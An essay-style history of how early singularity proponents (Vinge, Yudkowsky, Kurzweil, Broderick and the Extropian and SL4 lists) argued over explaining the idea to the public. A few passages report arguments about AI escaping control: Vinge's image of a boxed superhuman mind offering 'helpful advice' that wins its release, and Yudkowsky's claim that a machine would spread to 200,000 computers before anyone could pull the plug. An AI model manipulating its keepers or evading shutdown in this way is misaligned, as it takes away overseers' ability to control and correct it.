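# Explaining the Technological Singularity to the Public: the Early Dispute among Its Proponents

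## The singularity idea and the groups that first discussed it

The technological singularity is the hypothesised point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future radically different and hard to predict. In the 1990s the people discussing the idea were mostly science-fiction writers, a few speculative mathematicians and computer scientists, and subscribers to a few electronic mailing lists. From the middle of the decade the subscribers also argued about how widely to publicise it. Some wanted to explain the idea to anyone who would listen, others wanted to tell only selected people with talent or money to offer, and a few doubted that talking to outsiders would do any good. To follow the argument, a reader needs to know some of its history, who took part, and the odd vocabulary they used to talk about persuasion.

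### From von Neumann to Vinge

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Mathematicians use the word for a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam's account does not mention superhuman machines. Vinge (1993) quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and remarks that von Neumann still seems to be thinking of normal progress.

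The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) credits Good with the first clear statement of the hypothesis.

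Vernor Vinge, who made the singularity a topic of conversation, taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about linking a brain directly to a computer, and "True Names" (1981) features a mind that runs slowly on weak hardware. He first argued the case outside fiction in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He presented the full version at a symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993, sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed text the same year.

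Everybody on the lists had read Vinge's 1993 essay, or could at least cite it. Vinge claimed that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might arise: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge based the date largely on the steady improvement of hardware, but he also described how the prediction could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1993 might fall short of a brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. In that case, hardware progress would level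 off in the early 2000s, and no computer or network would ever wake up.

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their output before anyone used it. Vinge doubted that this would keep them under control. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner, given some years of their own time, would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to their release.

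Two other remarks in the essay bear on publicity, though Vinge did not offer them as advice about it. He expected the singularity to matter more and more in human affairs until the notion became commonplace, because ideas were spreading faster. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to reach the wider culture; by 1993 he thought it took about eighteen months. He also held that if the singularity could happen it would, even if every government were terrified of it, because each advance in automation gives too great an advantage to whoever has it. A reader who accepted both remarks might conclude that explaining the idea was unnecessary and that hiding it would not work. But Vinge thought people were still free to set the initial conditions, much as a small push can determine which way an avalanche goes. He admitted that nobody could be sure what the right push was, and most of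 the later dispute concerns that question.

### Three claims under one name

By the time the public heard of the singularity, the word covered at least three different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading participant in the earlier arguments, separated them most clearly, but only in September 2007. In a post on the blog of MIRI (2007), the research organisation then called the Singularity Institute, he attributed a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim to each school of thought.

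The *accelerating change* view holds that people expect about as much change as they have already lived through, which is too little because each advance in technology speeds up later ones. In the strong version, technological progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, and a forecaster can use them to predict roughly when artificial intelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky named the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

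The *prediction horizon*, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, is Vinge's claim that the future becomes stranger than most science fiction once something smarter than humans takes over the work of social and technical progress. Human brains have produced all of that progress so far. The strong version of the claim holds that nobody can predict anything about a world that superhuman minds run. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves a person could predict only by playing as well as it does.

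The *intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback loop, in which a machine improves its own intelligence and each improvement makes the next one easier. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process grows until it meets a physical limit. If each improvement led to only half of another, one improvement would yield 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which adds up to a single extra improvement, and the process would die out. A nuclear chain reaction has the same kind of threshold. Good's original argument does not show whether real machines would exceed this threshold.

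Yudkowsky had already given a simpler version in 1996, about speed alone. He supposed that computing speed doubles every two years and that machines of human ability take over the design work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on designers being held up only by thinking time, and not by factories, experiments or the laws of physics.

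The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict, as an example from Yudkowsky shows. Someone extends Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every eighteen months to two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. This contradicts the idea of a prediction horizon, beyond which the future can't be predicted. It also contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which progress would stop following the old curve as soon as machines did the work.

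Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people mashed the schools into "Singularity paste". He was more annoyed by a fourth meaning, which he thought newspaper readers kept reinventing, that the singularity is a religion for nerds who believe some huge technological event is about to happen. Proponents also contributed to the confusion. Within a couple of pages, Vinge's essay moves from the acceleration of technology to Good's runaway to a point where "our models must be discarded". The Extropians, the transhumanist group whose mailing list hosted much of the discussion, once gave another definition in their FAQ, the moment when technical development is fastest, just before it begins to slow. Anyone who wanted to explain "the singularity" to the public in the 1990s therefore had to choose among several meanings first.

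### The groups

Most of the dates come from an insider's history by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to found one of the organisations. The groups shared a broad commitment to transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Their views of the singularity differed. As late as 2005, Bostrom reported that some transhumanists thought it likely, while others expected no sudden change from AI.

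The Foresight Institute was the oldest of these groups. Drexler and Christine Peterson, his wife at the time, founded it in 1986, the year he published *Engines of Creation*. The book was about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom. The institute aimed to prepare the world for that technology and to work towards its safe use, so it had to talk to outsiders.

The Extropians began as the readers of a magazine. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More, who had come to California from Britain, changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself always to improve. He wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, and his own version had a clear libertarian leaning, with "spontaneous order" among its principles.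 The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks that its mailing list mattered more, and that many people first encountered transhumanist views there in the mid-1990s. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the surviving archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 45 messages a day.

Bostrom recalls Robin Hanson as one of the list's more thoughtful regulars in those years. Hanson thought like an economist and later worked as one. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) describes him as an associate professor at George Mason University. In September 1998 he collected a discussion of Vinge's singularity from the list, in which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued with one another and with Vinge.

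In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted a form of transhumanism that academics could respect, free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. Concern about how transhumanism looked to outsiders had therefore shaped an organisation well before most newspaper readers had heard the word "singularity". By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

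Smaller lists split off as well. A message in *Singularity mailing list* describes two of them, one on the nature of superintelligence and how to achieve it, the other on practical ways to prepare for the singularity and survive it. The most important split for this section came in April 1999, when Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new list in *LIST: Singularitarians*. Yudkowsky was still in his teens, a self-taught writer on AI and a prolific poster to the Extropians list, which he admired for "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also passed on three complaints about it: its members seldom discussed what to do now, none of those talking had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor. His new list was for people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible, and he approved each subscriber himself. Accordingly, from about 1999 the word "Singularitarian"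 meant someone who works to make a singularity come, rather than someone who believes that one will.

SL4 was a mailing list for people already comfortable with the idea of the singularity. It was running by 12 March 2000, when a subscriber forwarded a *Washington Post* article to it. Greg A (2000), the head of a small technology firm, replied some weeks later. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, one that preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. The list was small enough to be sociable and also had a chat room, which SL4 advertised as having a dozen or more people at any hour and as sometimes open to newcomers, who were not welcome on the list itself.

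The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that set out to build safe self-improving AI, followed in July 2000. By October, Yudkowsky was signing his messages as its research fellow.

Two other people in the later arguments had positions outside these groups. Ben Goertzel was an AI entrepreneur. His endorsement at the front of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* credits him with *The Structure of Intelligence* and lists him as chief technology officer of Webmind. Yudkowsky had already listed Webmind's software in 1999 as a suitable subject for the Singularitarians. Kurzweil was an inventor and businessman whose books reached a far larger audience than any mailing list.

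### Memes and shock levels

All these groups borrowed terms from biology to talk about persuasion. The zoologist Richard Dawkins had coined "meme" in 1976 for an idea regarded as something that copies itself from mind to mind, much as a gene does from body to body. If ideas spread because of their features, someone can design those features, and list members called this work memetic engineering.

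In practice the phrase covered fairly ordinary publicity work. When Yudkowsky drew up subject tags for the Singularitarian list, the first was "MEME: Popularizing the Singularity". Under it he put data on how people react to the idea, questions about what to say in an interview or on a web page, lessons from past interviews, and advice on where to publish a futuristic paper. The biological language was somewhat cold towards listeners, because it described their minds as places where the meme either copies itself or does not. It also made wording a technical problem. In an undated note the Foresight Institute advised that one way to move people towards more radical ideas was "through careful choice of wording", and that its readers could rework the most radical memes to make them friendlier to newcomers.

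The note introduced Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels, which Foresight called a key tool of memetic engineering. The scale, published in 1999, ranks technologies by how radical they are and people by the most radical ones they can consider calmly.

| Level | Technologies a person at this level can consider calmly | Whom Yudkowsky placed there |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Those of everyday life, such as television | The average person |
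| SL1 | The visible frontier, such as virtual reality | Technology enthusiasts, programmers |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, major genetic engineering | The average science-fiction fan |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, "uploading" a mind into a computer | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | Superhuman intelligence and the singularity | Singularitarians |

Foresight suggested a rough test: a reader has found the right level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones flaky. The scale appeals to would-be popularisers because it treats the public's belief that they are mad as a gap they could close in steps.

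The scale's meaning was less clear. In a reply on the Extropians list dated 14 October, Yudkowsky (2000) insisted that it measured what no longer shocks a person. Someone at SL2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Age believers, whom another subscriber had rated high, at about minus three, because pyramids could still impress them. But he conceded that nearly everyone used the levels to describe what people find fascinating, and said that he should probably revise the document to match.

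A third reading treated the levels as degrees of being right. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a blog post, observes that people's levels mostly rise as they learn, and that those at the top regard this as progress towards the truth. That ought to be suspicious, because a person who can foresee raising an estimate should raise it already. The post's explanation is that people picture only the single most likely future. If an ignorant futurist gives molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion a 20% chance each, and a better-informed one gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%, both expect 0.8 of a new technology on average. But the most likely future is no change for the first and nanotechnology for the second, so the second seems to be three levels higher. The post exempts SL4, which rests on a single technology. Commenters objected that Yudkowsky had defined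 the scale by comfort and not belief, and they were right about the original definition. Still, the two were easy to confuse, and this mattered to the dispute because the scale does not distinguish a listener who has heard the argument and rejects it from one who is too shocked to consider it.

### The surviving record

The evidence for what these people thought about publicity comes from public mailing list archives, documents they put on the web, and later recollections. The archives are the best evidence because they show named people disagreeing on known dates, before anyone knew how things would turn out.

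The public archives have large gaps. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom, a long-standing Extropian, told the group's mailing list that it had once been for paying members only, that members were not allowed to copy messages to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999), who had thought the list started in 1996, replied on 16 June and compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. The Singularitarian list also restricted sharing, asking subscribers to treat every message as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it public. People who thought the idea should stay among a few had good reason to say so on restricted lists like these, so the public archives probably under-represent them.

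The web documents and recollections need checking against each other. Yudkowsky's April 1999 announcement gives the launch date as 11 April in the covering message but as "Sunday, March 11th" in the charter below it. Only the April date fell on a Sunday. In a 2007 post, he credited Vinge with coining the word "singularity", although Vinge's essay quotes von Neumann using it.

The archives mainly record the people who posted. Two thousand people wrote to the Extropians list in its archived years, but their messages don't show how many others read without posting, or came across the idea, disliked the people discussing it and left. The two sides were guessing at these people's reactions.

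## The case for explaining the singularity to the public

Those who wanted to explain the singularity to outsiders mostly argued for it briefly, in messages about something else. In June 2002, for example, Ben Goertzel told the SL4 list that Ray Kurzweil "IS putting effort into helping people understand the Singularity". Goertzel was sure that Kurzweil did this partly to nudge the singularity in a better direction, one "not too thoroughly polluted by peoples' fear and uncomprehension". On this view, the public's state of mind can affect how the singularity turns out, so explaining it to them is useful work.

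These words come from a reply by Yudkowsky (2002), *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, which quotes three sentences by Goertzel. No copy of the original message or its thread has been found. The first sentence contains a "however", so Goertzel was evidently contrasting Kurzweil with someone or something, and he may have given reasons that Yudkowsky did not quote.

Yudkowsky replied that Kurzweil only wanted to predict the singularity and had no interest in steering it. But Goertzel's argument doesn't depend on Kurzweil's motive, because a book can make its readers less afraid whatever its author intended. Yudkowsky himself thought Kurzweil's activities were "probably a net benefit", though an accidental one.

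In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) wrote that Kurzweil seemed to play down how radical the change would be, and at times described a future much like the present "but with funkier technology around". He still recommended that newcomers start with Kurzweil's popular books and Damien Broderick's *The Spike* before moving on to the "more radical ideas" of Yudkowsky and the futurist John Smart. He later compiled his own reading list, *Radical Futurism for Newbies*, which includes the opening chapter of Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

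### Moore and the Roman comparison

On Saturday 15 June 2002, about seventy minutes before Yudkowsky sent his reply to SL4, a subscriber named Martin Moore made a different case on the Extropians list. Subscribers had been laughing at Kasparov, the chess champion whom Deep Blue had beaten in 1997, for saying "I don't see how we can exist". Lee Corbin, another subscriber, agreed that the remark was laughable but thought it should also worry them. He thought it showed how much anxiety these subjects cause, and how unreliable the subscribers' sense of other people's reactions had become after years of reading far-out material.

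Moore (2002) took this further in *Kasparov and threats to the singularity*, telling the list that small groups at the front of a movement often forget that the average person "has absolutely no tools" for dealing with the impact of their technology. The subscribers had acquired such tools without noticing, through years of argument about ethics, existence, fear and hope. He thought some of Kurzweil's or Broderick's writing would help Kasparov, less by improving his understanding of the singularity than by giving him the outlook he needed "to accept and welcome Change".

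Moore said that the programmers and theorists on the list had no duty to develop a philosophy, publish a novel or write a screenplay themselves, but that history suggested the people who do such things fill a vital role.

He then gave those people an extra responsibility, using an example from the eighteenth century. Reformers in America and France both admired the early Roman republic, and even posed for portraits in togas. In Moore's telling, the Americans took their idea of Rome from Joseph Addison's *Cato*, a dry and moralising work about a virtuous politician, with which George Washington was "basically obsessed". The French took theirs from the paintings of Jacques-Louis David, in which Romans plot against one another and execute traitors in their own families. Quoting the writer Richard Brookhiser's quip "As they showed them, so they reaped", Moore suggested that each revolution came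 to resemble its picture of Rome.

Moore's history is loose. Moore thought the Americans had found a translation of *Cato*, but Addison wrote the play in English in 1713. David's painting of Brutus with the bodies of his executed sons went on show in Paris in 1789, some weeks after the fall of the Bastille, so it can't have set off the revolution. Each public may also have liked the Rome that suited its existing politics. Still, Moore used the comparison to make a claim missing from Goertzel's three sentences, that a subject can reach a huge audience and do good or harm depending on how writers and artists portray it. If that is right, the case for popularisation depends on doing it well, and a frightening or bloodthirsty bestseller could do more harm than having no bestseller at all.

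### The popular books

Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic who subscribed to the Extropians list, deliberately wrote for the general public. On 1 December 1996, about halfway through his manuscript, he told the list that he and his publisher hoped for a "*huge*" audience. He had called the book *The Spike* because the word was shorter than "singularity" and, he thought, easier for people who weren't physicists or mathematicians. The word describes the shape of a graph of progress that suddenly shoots upwards. Years later he told Locus (2005), a science-fiction trade magazine, that "singularity" had seemed clunky and "spike" had "an edgier feel".

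Broderick's book appeared in Australia in 1997, and by August he was hoarse from interviews. He reported that most interviewers were fascinated, "plus the mandatory shivers of terror". A radio presenter in Perth was neither fascinated nor frightened. She asked him what people would be wearing in 2050, after he had told her that within fifty years nanotechnology would destroy and remake the economy, genetic engineering would modify the body, and machines smarter than people would extend the brain.

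Yudkowsky had complained that Broderick pretended in the book to be shocked by ideas he had lived with for years. Broderick admitted this and said he had borrowed a "faux-shocked tone" from Ed Regis, who had written about the same people earlier, to ease readers into the more extreme topics. He said the tone might annoy people who already knew the ideas, but it suited the thousands or millions who would begin, like the presenter, by asking about clothes. He wanted readers to feel a little alarmed at first, alongside an author who seemed to share the feeling, and then to keep reading.

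For the American edition of 2001, Broderick made the opening more accessible, updated the examples and added a long closing chapter on how and when various thinkers believed a singularity might come, ending with Yudkowsky's views. He also asked list members who liked the book to post reviews on booksellers' websites, "for the good of the memes (not to mention my bank balance)". A reviewer in Publishers Weekly thought *The Spike* might bring the debate to a more mainstream audience, but suspected that its vocabulary was still too specialised for the average reader. The New York Public Library included the book on its list for teenagers, according to the publisher, Macmillan.

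Kurzweil wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) for general readers, mainly to change how they forecast. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises the later book's argument from accelerating change, which is that people assume progress is linear when it is largely exponential. Suppose the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every year. Someone who expects the first year's gain to repeat each year will predict 11 times the original computing power after ten years, but the actual figure will be 1,024 times. Readers can accept this point without holding any view about superhuman minds, which helps to explain why Kurzweil's version of the singularity spread so widely.

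He worked to get readers' attention. By February 2001 his website had a summary of the 2005 book, which a subscriber, J. R. Molloy, pasted into a message to the Extropians that month. The summary begins by promising readers $40 trillion for reading and understanding it. Another subscriber, Hal, said the line had hooked him, but joked that he had checked his pockets and hadn't found the money.

Goertzel believed in 2004 that Kurzweil was "quite concerned" to encourage ordinary people not to be afraid. Kurzweil's own public answers fit that description. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002), a public question session on SCIFI.COM on 11 June 2002, Kurzweil said that machine intelligence would come from within human civilisation and was "not an alien invasion". He said that people who chose to stay unenhanced would find the superintelligences acting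 as their "transcendent servants", and that life would seem "progressively more exciting". He mentioned dangers, including an unstoppable engineered germ, but asked listeners only to be willing to merge with the technology eventually. When Spicer (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil Interview*, asked how he would explain his vision to an intelligent twelve-year-old, Kurzweil answered that he would explain it the same way as to anyone else.

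Between them, Goertzel, Moore and the two authors had at least four reasons for speaking to the public. They tended not to separate these reasons, but each depends on different assumptions, so some could be wrong even if others are right.

### Does understanding reduce fear?

A subscriber posting as Technotranscendence, in a reply to Moore the same day, described one way a fearful public could make the singularity worse, which Goertzel's quoted words leave unexplained. The subscriber argued that technological change would continue unless a global disaster or a new dark age stopped it. Society could support it, leave it alone or try to suppress it, but suppression would only push the work underground, where people would do it "probably in the worst possible way". If it is frightened voters who demand suppression, calming them makes the outcome safer.

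The argument assumes that people fear the singularity because they don't understand it, which is doubtful. In September 1997 Yudkowsky traced the fear of being wiped out to xenophobia. Eric Watt Forste, who was not himself afraid of the singularity, objected that he had been robbed at knifepoint and that someone had held a gun to his head. Such experiences teach people that some things really are out to get them, and the resulting fear is not prejudice. More information about superhuman machines would not obviously cure it.

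The proponents' own opinions were not especially soothing either. Goertzel wrote in 2004 that humanity's time as "Kings of the Earth" was almost inevitably ending and that the dangers might be significant. Vinge told the SCIFI.COM audience that arms races against the clock would be the most likely to "end in hellish disasters". Someone who understood both men perfectly might well be more frightened than before. The case for explaining the singularity is stronger if it doesn't depend on reassuring people. Explanation could replace a general dread with particular worries that people can do something about, and Moore's talk of "tools" suggests this more modest aim.

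The argument also assumes that people can influence the singularity. In his 2004 essay, Goertzel listed three possibilities: present choices decide which of several very different futures comes about, everything settles into the same state whatever people do, or humanity joins a realm that other minds already occupy and how it gets there makes little difference. He had "no idea" how likely each was. His uncertainty makes his confident sentence of 2002 look more like a hope, but it doesn't defeat the case for publicity. Effort can change the outcome only under the first possibility, so someone who wants to help may as well act as if it were true.

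### Unknown recruits

A wide audience may also include people who could do the work. Insiders can't pick them out beforehand, because a talented student who has never heard of the singularity looks like any other student. Publicity can reach these people without anyone having to find them. Even a very low success rate can be enough. If a book has 100,000 readers and one in ten thousand becomes a serious contributor, the movement gains ten contributors, which is a useful number for such a small group.

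Yudkowsky granted part of this, even in his reply to Goertzel. He wrote that people who became interested through Kurzweil might search the web for "Singularity" and "subsequently end up at the Singularity Institute". But he complained that Kurzweil did nothing to help them get there. He wanted Kurzweil either to use his next book to urge college students to enter relevant professions, or to put some money into research on modelling the brain.

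The SCIFI.COM chat, held a few days earlier, shows what he meant. A programmer using the name Singu asked whether there were projects "someone like me can help with". Kurzweil replied that the singularity would emerge from thousands of smaller advances and that there was "no single Singularity study". Vinge described several paths to it, from pure AI to better human memory. Neither gave Singu a project or an organisation to write to, although Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, was also in the audience and asked two questions. One exchange proves little about how often this happened, but it does show that the recruiting argument depends on somebody telling interested readers where to go next, as well as on a large readership.

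### Notice of what is coming

If a singularity would change everyone's life, everyone has some claim to hear about it beforehand. This moral argument could hold even if publicity neither calmed nor recruited anyone. In June 2002 Technotranscendence came close to making it, warning that suppression would leave "the vast mass of humanity" unprepared. The warning was about bans, but proponents who keep quiet leave people just as uninformed.

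The magazine The Futurist made a more democratic version of the argument when it introduced a 2006 article by Kurzweil. It asked whether any object would still be valuable once nanotechnology could make all of them, and what would become of restraint when people could satisfy an urge almost as soon as they felt it. It said that Kurzweil, his devotees and his critics could not settle such questions immediately, but that it was important for the questions to be asked repeatedly and "by as many people as possible", which meant well beyond the enthusiasts.

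Explaining the singularity could help the public prepare for it and give them a say in it, but these benefits depend on different conditions. If people can do something to prepare, a warning is useful even when nobody can change the outcome, as with a flood. Having a say is useful only if the outcome is still open. Kurzweil's position was awkward because he treated the outcome as only partly open. In a later set of answers for Science Cheerleaders, he said that the exponential growth of information technology would continue "inexorably", but added that technology had always been a double-edged sword and that it mattered how people applied it. On that account, the public has some say over how the technology is used but none over whether it arrives.

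The argument that people have a right to be warned also depends on the forecast being good enough to pass on. The forecast need not be certain, since people expect warnings of unlikely floods, but a warning with no real basis only wastes their time or frightens them. This argument also requires the writer to include the dangers, whereas under the argument from fear, a writer who wants to calm people has a reason to play them down. Whether it was fair to leave most people out altogether was a separate dispute.

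### Who defines the idea

Proponents could not keep the subject to themselves by staying silent, because others were free to describe it. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that the idea would become commonplace. If he was right, proponents could only choose whether to add their own account.

Even when experts were present, someone else could define the singularity before they did. The moderator of the SCIFI.COM chat opened by saying that the singularity referred to "the geometric rate of the growth of technology" and to the idea that this would lead to a superhuman machine. When the host asked how far off it was, Kurzweil said that they had better discuss what it was first, and Vinge agreed that there were "lots of different takes". Technotranscendence described a similar problem in business, where a dot-com that led its industry in technology lost to a rival with a worse product but more funding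 and better marketing.

Sometimes the rival was another populariser. In *The Singularity*, an essay for the website Edge, Kurzweil wrote for general readers about the merging of human and machine intelligence and how it would look to people who preferred to stay biological. He also wrote that a new era was beginning, adding, "I call it 'the Singularity.'" On 30 March 2002 Broderick told the Extropians that he respected Kurzweil's recent publicity work but that this sentence bothered him a lot. He parodied it by saying that he had just driven a self-powered vehicle and "I call it 'a bicycle'".

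The complaint had some merit, though Kurzweil did not always ignore his predecessors. A month earlier, his website had published More and Kurzweil (2002), *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, in which he called More one of the earliest pioneers of the subject. Broderick himself had tried to replace Vinge's word with his own, and Broderick (2012) still described *The Spike* as the first book-length treatment of the singularity.

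Kurzweil won that contest. A writer at The New Atlantis, looking for something to give people who had never heard of the singularity, called *The Singularity Is Near* "probably now the standard introductory text", though he found it long and repetitive. This supports the claim that whoever explains an idea to a large public gets to define it. It gives much less support to the hope that many insiders could have kept their preferred definition by each publishing a version, because they did not agree on one and readers had no particular reason to choose the most careful version.

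The case also depended on timing. In May 2006 Bob Seidensticker asked Yudkowsky on SL4 whether they should "sound the alarm" about irresponsible predictions that the public believed because it had nothing better. Yudkowsky answered that popular futurism was "screwed up far beyond the point where I could repair it", unless he devoted his whole life to it, and that he had "larger fish to fry". If he was right, the argument for reaching the public before bad predictions did had been strongest ten years earlier, when Broderick was halfway through his book and hardly anyone outside the mailing lists had an opinion to correct.

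## The case for saying little to the public

Yudkowsky had "larger fish" to deal with, which was a reason for him to leave popularisation to others. Other reasons for saying little applied to everyone on the lists. Some subscribers expected that explaining the singularity would frighten people into opposing the whole enterprise. Others thought that it would arrive whether or not the public understood it, or that a small group could bring it about alone. The people who knew the idea best also could not agree on what it was. Hardly any of them argued for outright silence, at least on the public lists, and some of these reasons are better arguments for speaking differently, or to fewer people, than for silence.

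### Frightening the listeners

Damien R. Sullivan, a 22-year-old with a Caltech email address, posted to the Extropians list on 23 September as The Low Golden Willow (1997), in *LIT*. Some subscribers, whom he called "Rapturists", had asked for ideas on how to spread the word about the singularity. Sullivan warned that doing so "in current format" could be a mistake. Vinge had admitted that he would be more comfortable regarding these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. Sullivan asked how most people would react if the idea disturbed Vinge and some of the subscribers. He expected them to find "Unknown Kadath", a singularity story known on the list, horrifying rather than inspiring. He also thought that talk of inevitability would make them panic and "try to stop you all the more".

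Sullivan recommended telling the public a better story rather than staying silent. He preferred Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a society in which humans live comfortably alongside superhuman machines called Minds. The Culture also has immortality and genetic modification, but Banks assumes that the humans who start the process are civilised and that their successors stay that way. Sullivan conceded that drug glands and 400-year lifespans would still frighten many readers. But he thought a reader could accept the Culture with some tolerance and a broader outlook, whereas Vinge's version left people wondering whether humanity would be "convicted of inefficiency and wiped out". The advice suited Sullivan, who thought something like the Culture was as likely as a singularity, but it was less useful to anyone who believed Vinge's frightening version.

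Yudkowsky (1997), in *Singularity*, replied the next day with a theory about age. He was 18, had used a Macintosh since he was about seven, and found the singularity "warm and cozy". He thought people who first used computers as adults could learn to use them as tools, but that there might be a hardwired period in childhood that determines what someone will regard as a person. Under this theory, anyone who had a computer before that period ended would not find machine minds alien.

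Other subscribers soon offered cases that did not seem to fit Yudkowsky's theory about generations. Dan Clemmensen, who suspected that he was one of the Rapturists, was 47 and had first encountered a computer at 20, but was optimistic anyway. Yudkowsky answered that anyone could make themselves comfortable with an idea, and that he was talking about instinct. Sullivan said that he was only four years older than Yudkowsky and had no objection to AI or to uploading his own mind, but was afraid of "being wiped out", perhaps by something like the Blight, the malevolent superintelligence in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Yudkowsky compared this to the fear that someone who had never been in a car would feel on a motorway. Regular passengers know that a crash at 60 miles an hour could kill them, but speed no longer scares them. He said he would be careful about a Blight without being frightened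 of the singularity. He also called his theory "just a suggestion".

Yudkowsky's reply does not answer Sullivan's warning, because Sullivan had predicted how most people would react and Yudkowsky explained why he himself did not react that way. If the theory was right, it supported Sullivan. Yudkowsky later set 2010 as the target date for a self-improving AI. Someone who, like him, had first used a computer at seven in 1986 would be about 31 by then, and most voters, politicians and company directors would be older. Sullivan also didn't think the young were different enough to help. Judging by Caltech, where few people were technophobes, he suspected that the fraction who would welcome Vinge's singularity was "still minuscule". The comparison with cars is also weak, because passengers are calm after making many journeys and learning roughly how often one ends badly, and nobody had that kind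 of experience with superhuman machines.

Yudkowsky gave a better reply two days later, describing the harm people can do if they have not grasped the idea. He had received letters from sceptics who thought that enhanced intelligence would not be very powerful, and that its makers could therefore ignore the most elementary precautions. One proposed to "pull the plug" if the machine began to look dangerous. A subscriber to the list wanted to keep it confined and release it only if it convinced its keepers. Yudkowsky said that such measures would not hold him, let alone anything smarter, and that by the time anyone tried to pull the plug, the machine would be running on 200,000 computers around the world.

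Unlike the theory about generations, this reply identifies a harm in staying silent. But the people who most need the explanation are those who might build such a machine or be responsible for guarding it. A bus driver who believes the machine could simply be unplugged endangers nobody. The reply is therefore a good argument for explaining the singularity to engineers and their overseers, but a much weaker one for explaining it to everybody.

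Another reply was that silence would not work. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which also set out which audiences to approach and when, said of the idea that "if we don't spread it, someone else will". Yudkowsky was willing to tone down introductory material for fear of panicking people, but not the advanced websites. He expected opponents to accuse the Singularitarians of plotting the end of humanity whether they admitted to it or not. The argument is persuasive over a long period, but he hoped to finish by 2010 and preferably by 2005, so a few quiet years might have been all he needed.

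An explanation could also harm a listener who liked it. In December 1996 another subscriber, Anders Sandberg, had warned the Extropians that the singularity was the kind of idea that can lead to cultishness and passivity. Yudkowsky had found it incredible that anyone could read about the singularity and then sit back and wait for it. The following August, Yudkowsky (1997) reported in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* that a professor he knew had done almost exactly that. The professor, who was working on more efficient chickens, read Yudkowsky's essay on the singularity, liked it, and said he might retire, since all his work was going to be obsolete anyway. Yudkowsky asked whether feeding more people wouldn't help bring about the singularity. The professor agreed and decided not to retire.

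Yudkowsky admitted that Sandberg had been right and asked the list how to present the idea so that this would not happen again. A short conversation fixed the problem in this one case, but a writer cannot have that conversation with every reader of a book.

### An event that would come anyway

The professor had drawn a sensible conclusion from the doubtful premise that the singularity will happen whatever anyone does. If that is true, there is little point in working towards it, and that includes explaining it. In April 1999, after Yudkowsky had announced the Singularitarian list, Lyle Burkhead asked on the Extropians list whether the singularity was inevitable or depended on what particular people did.

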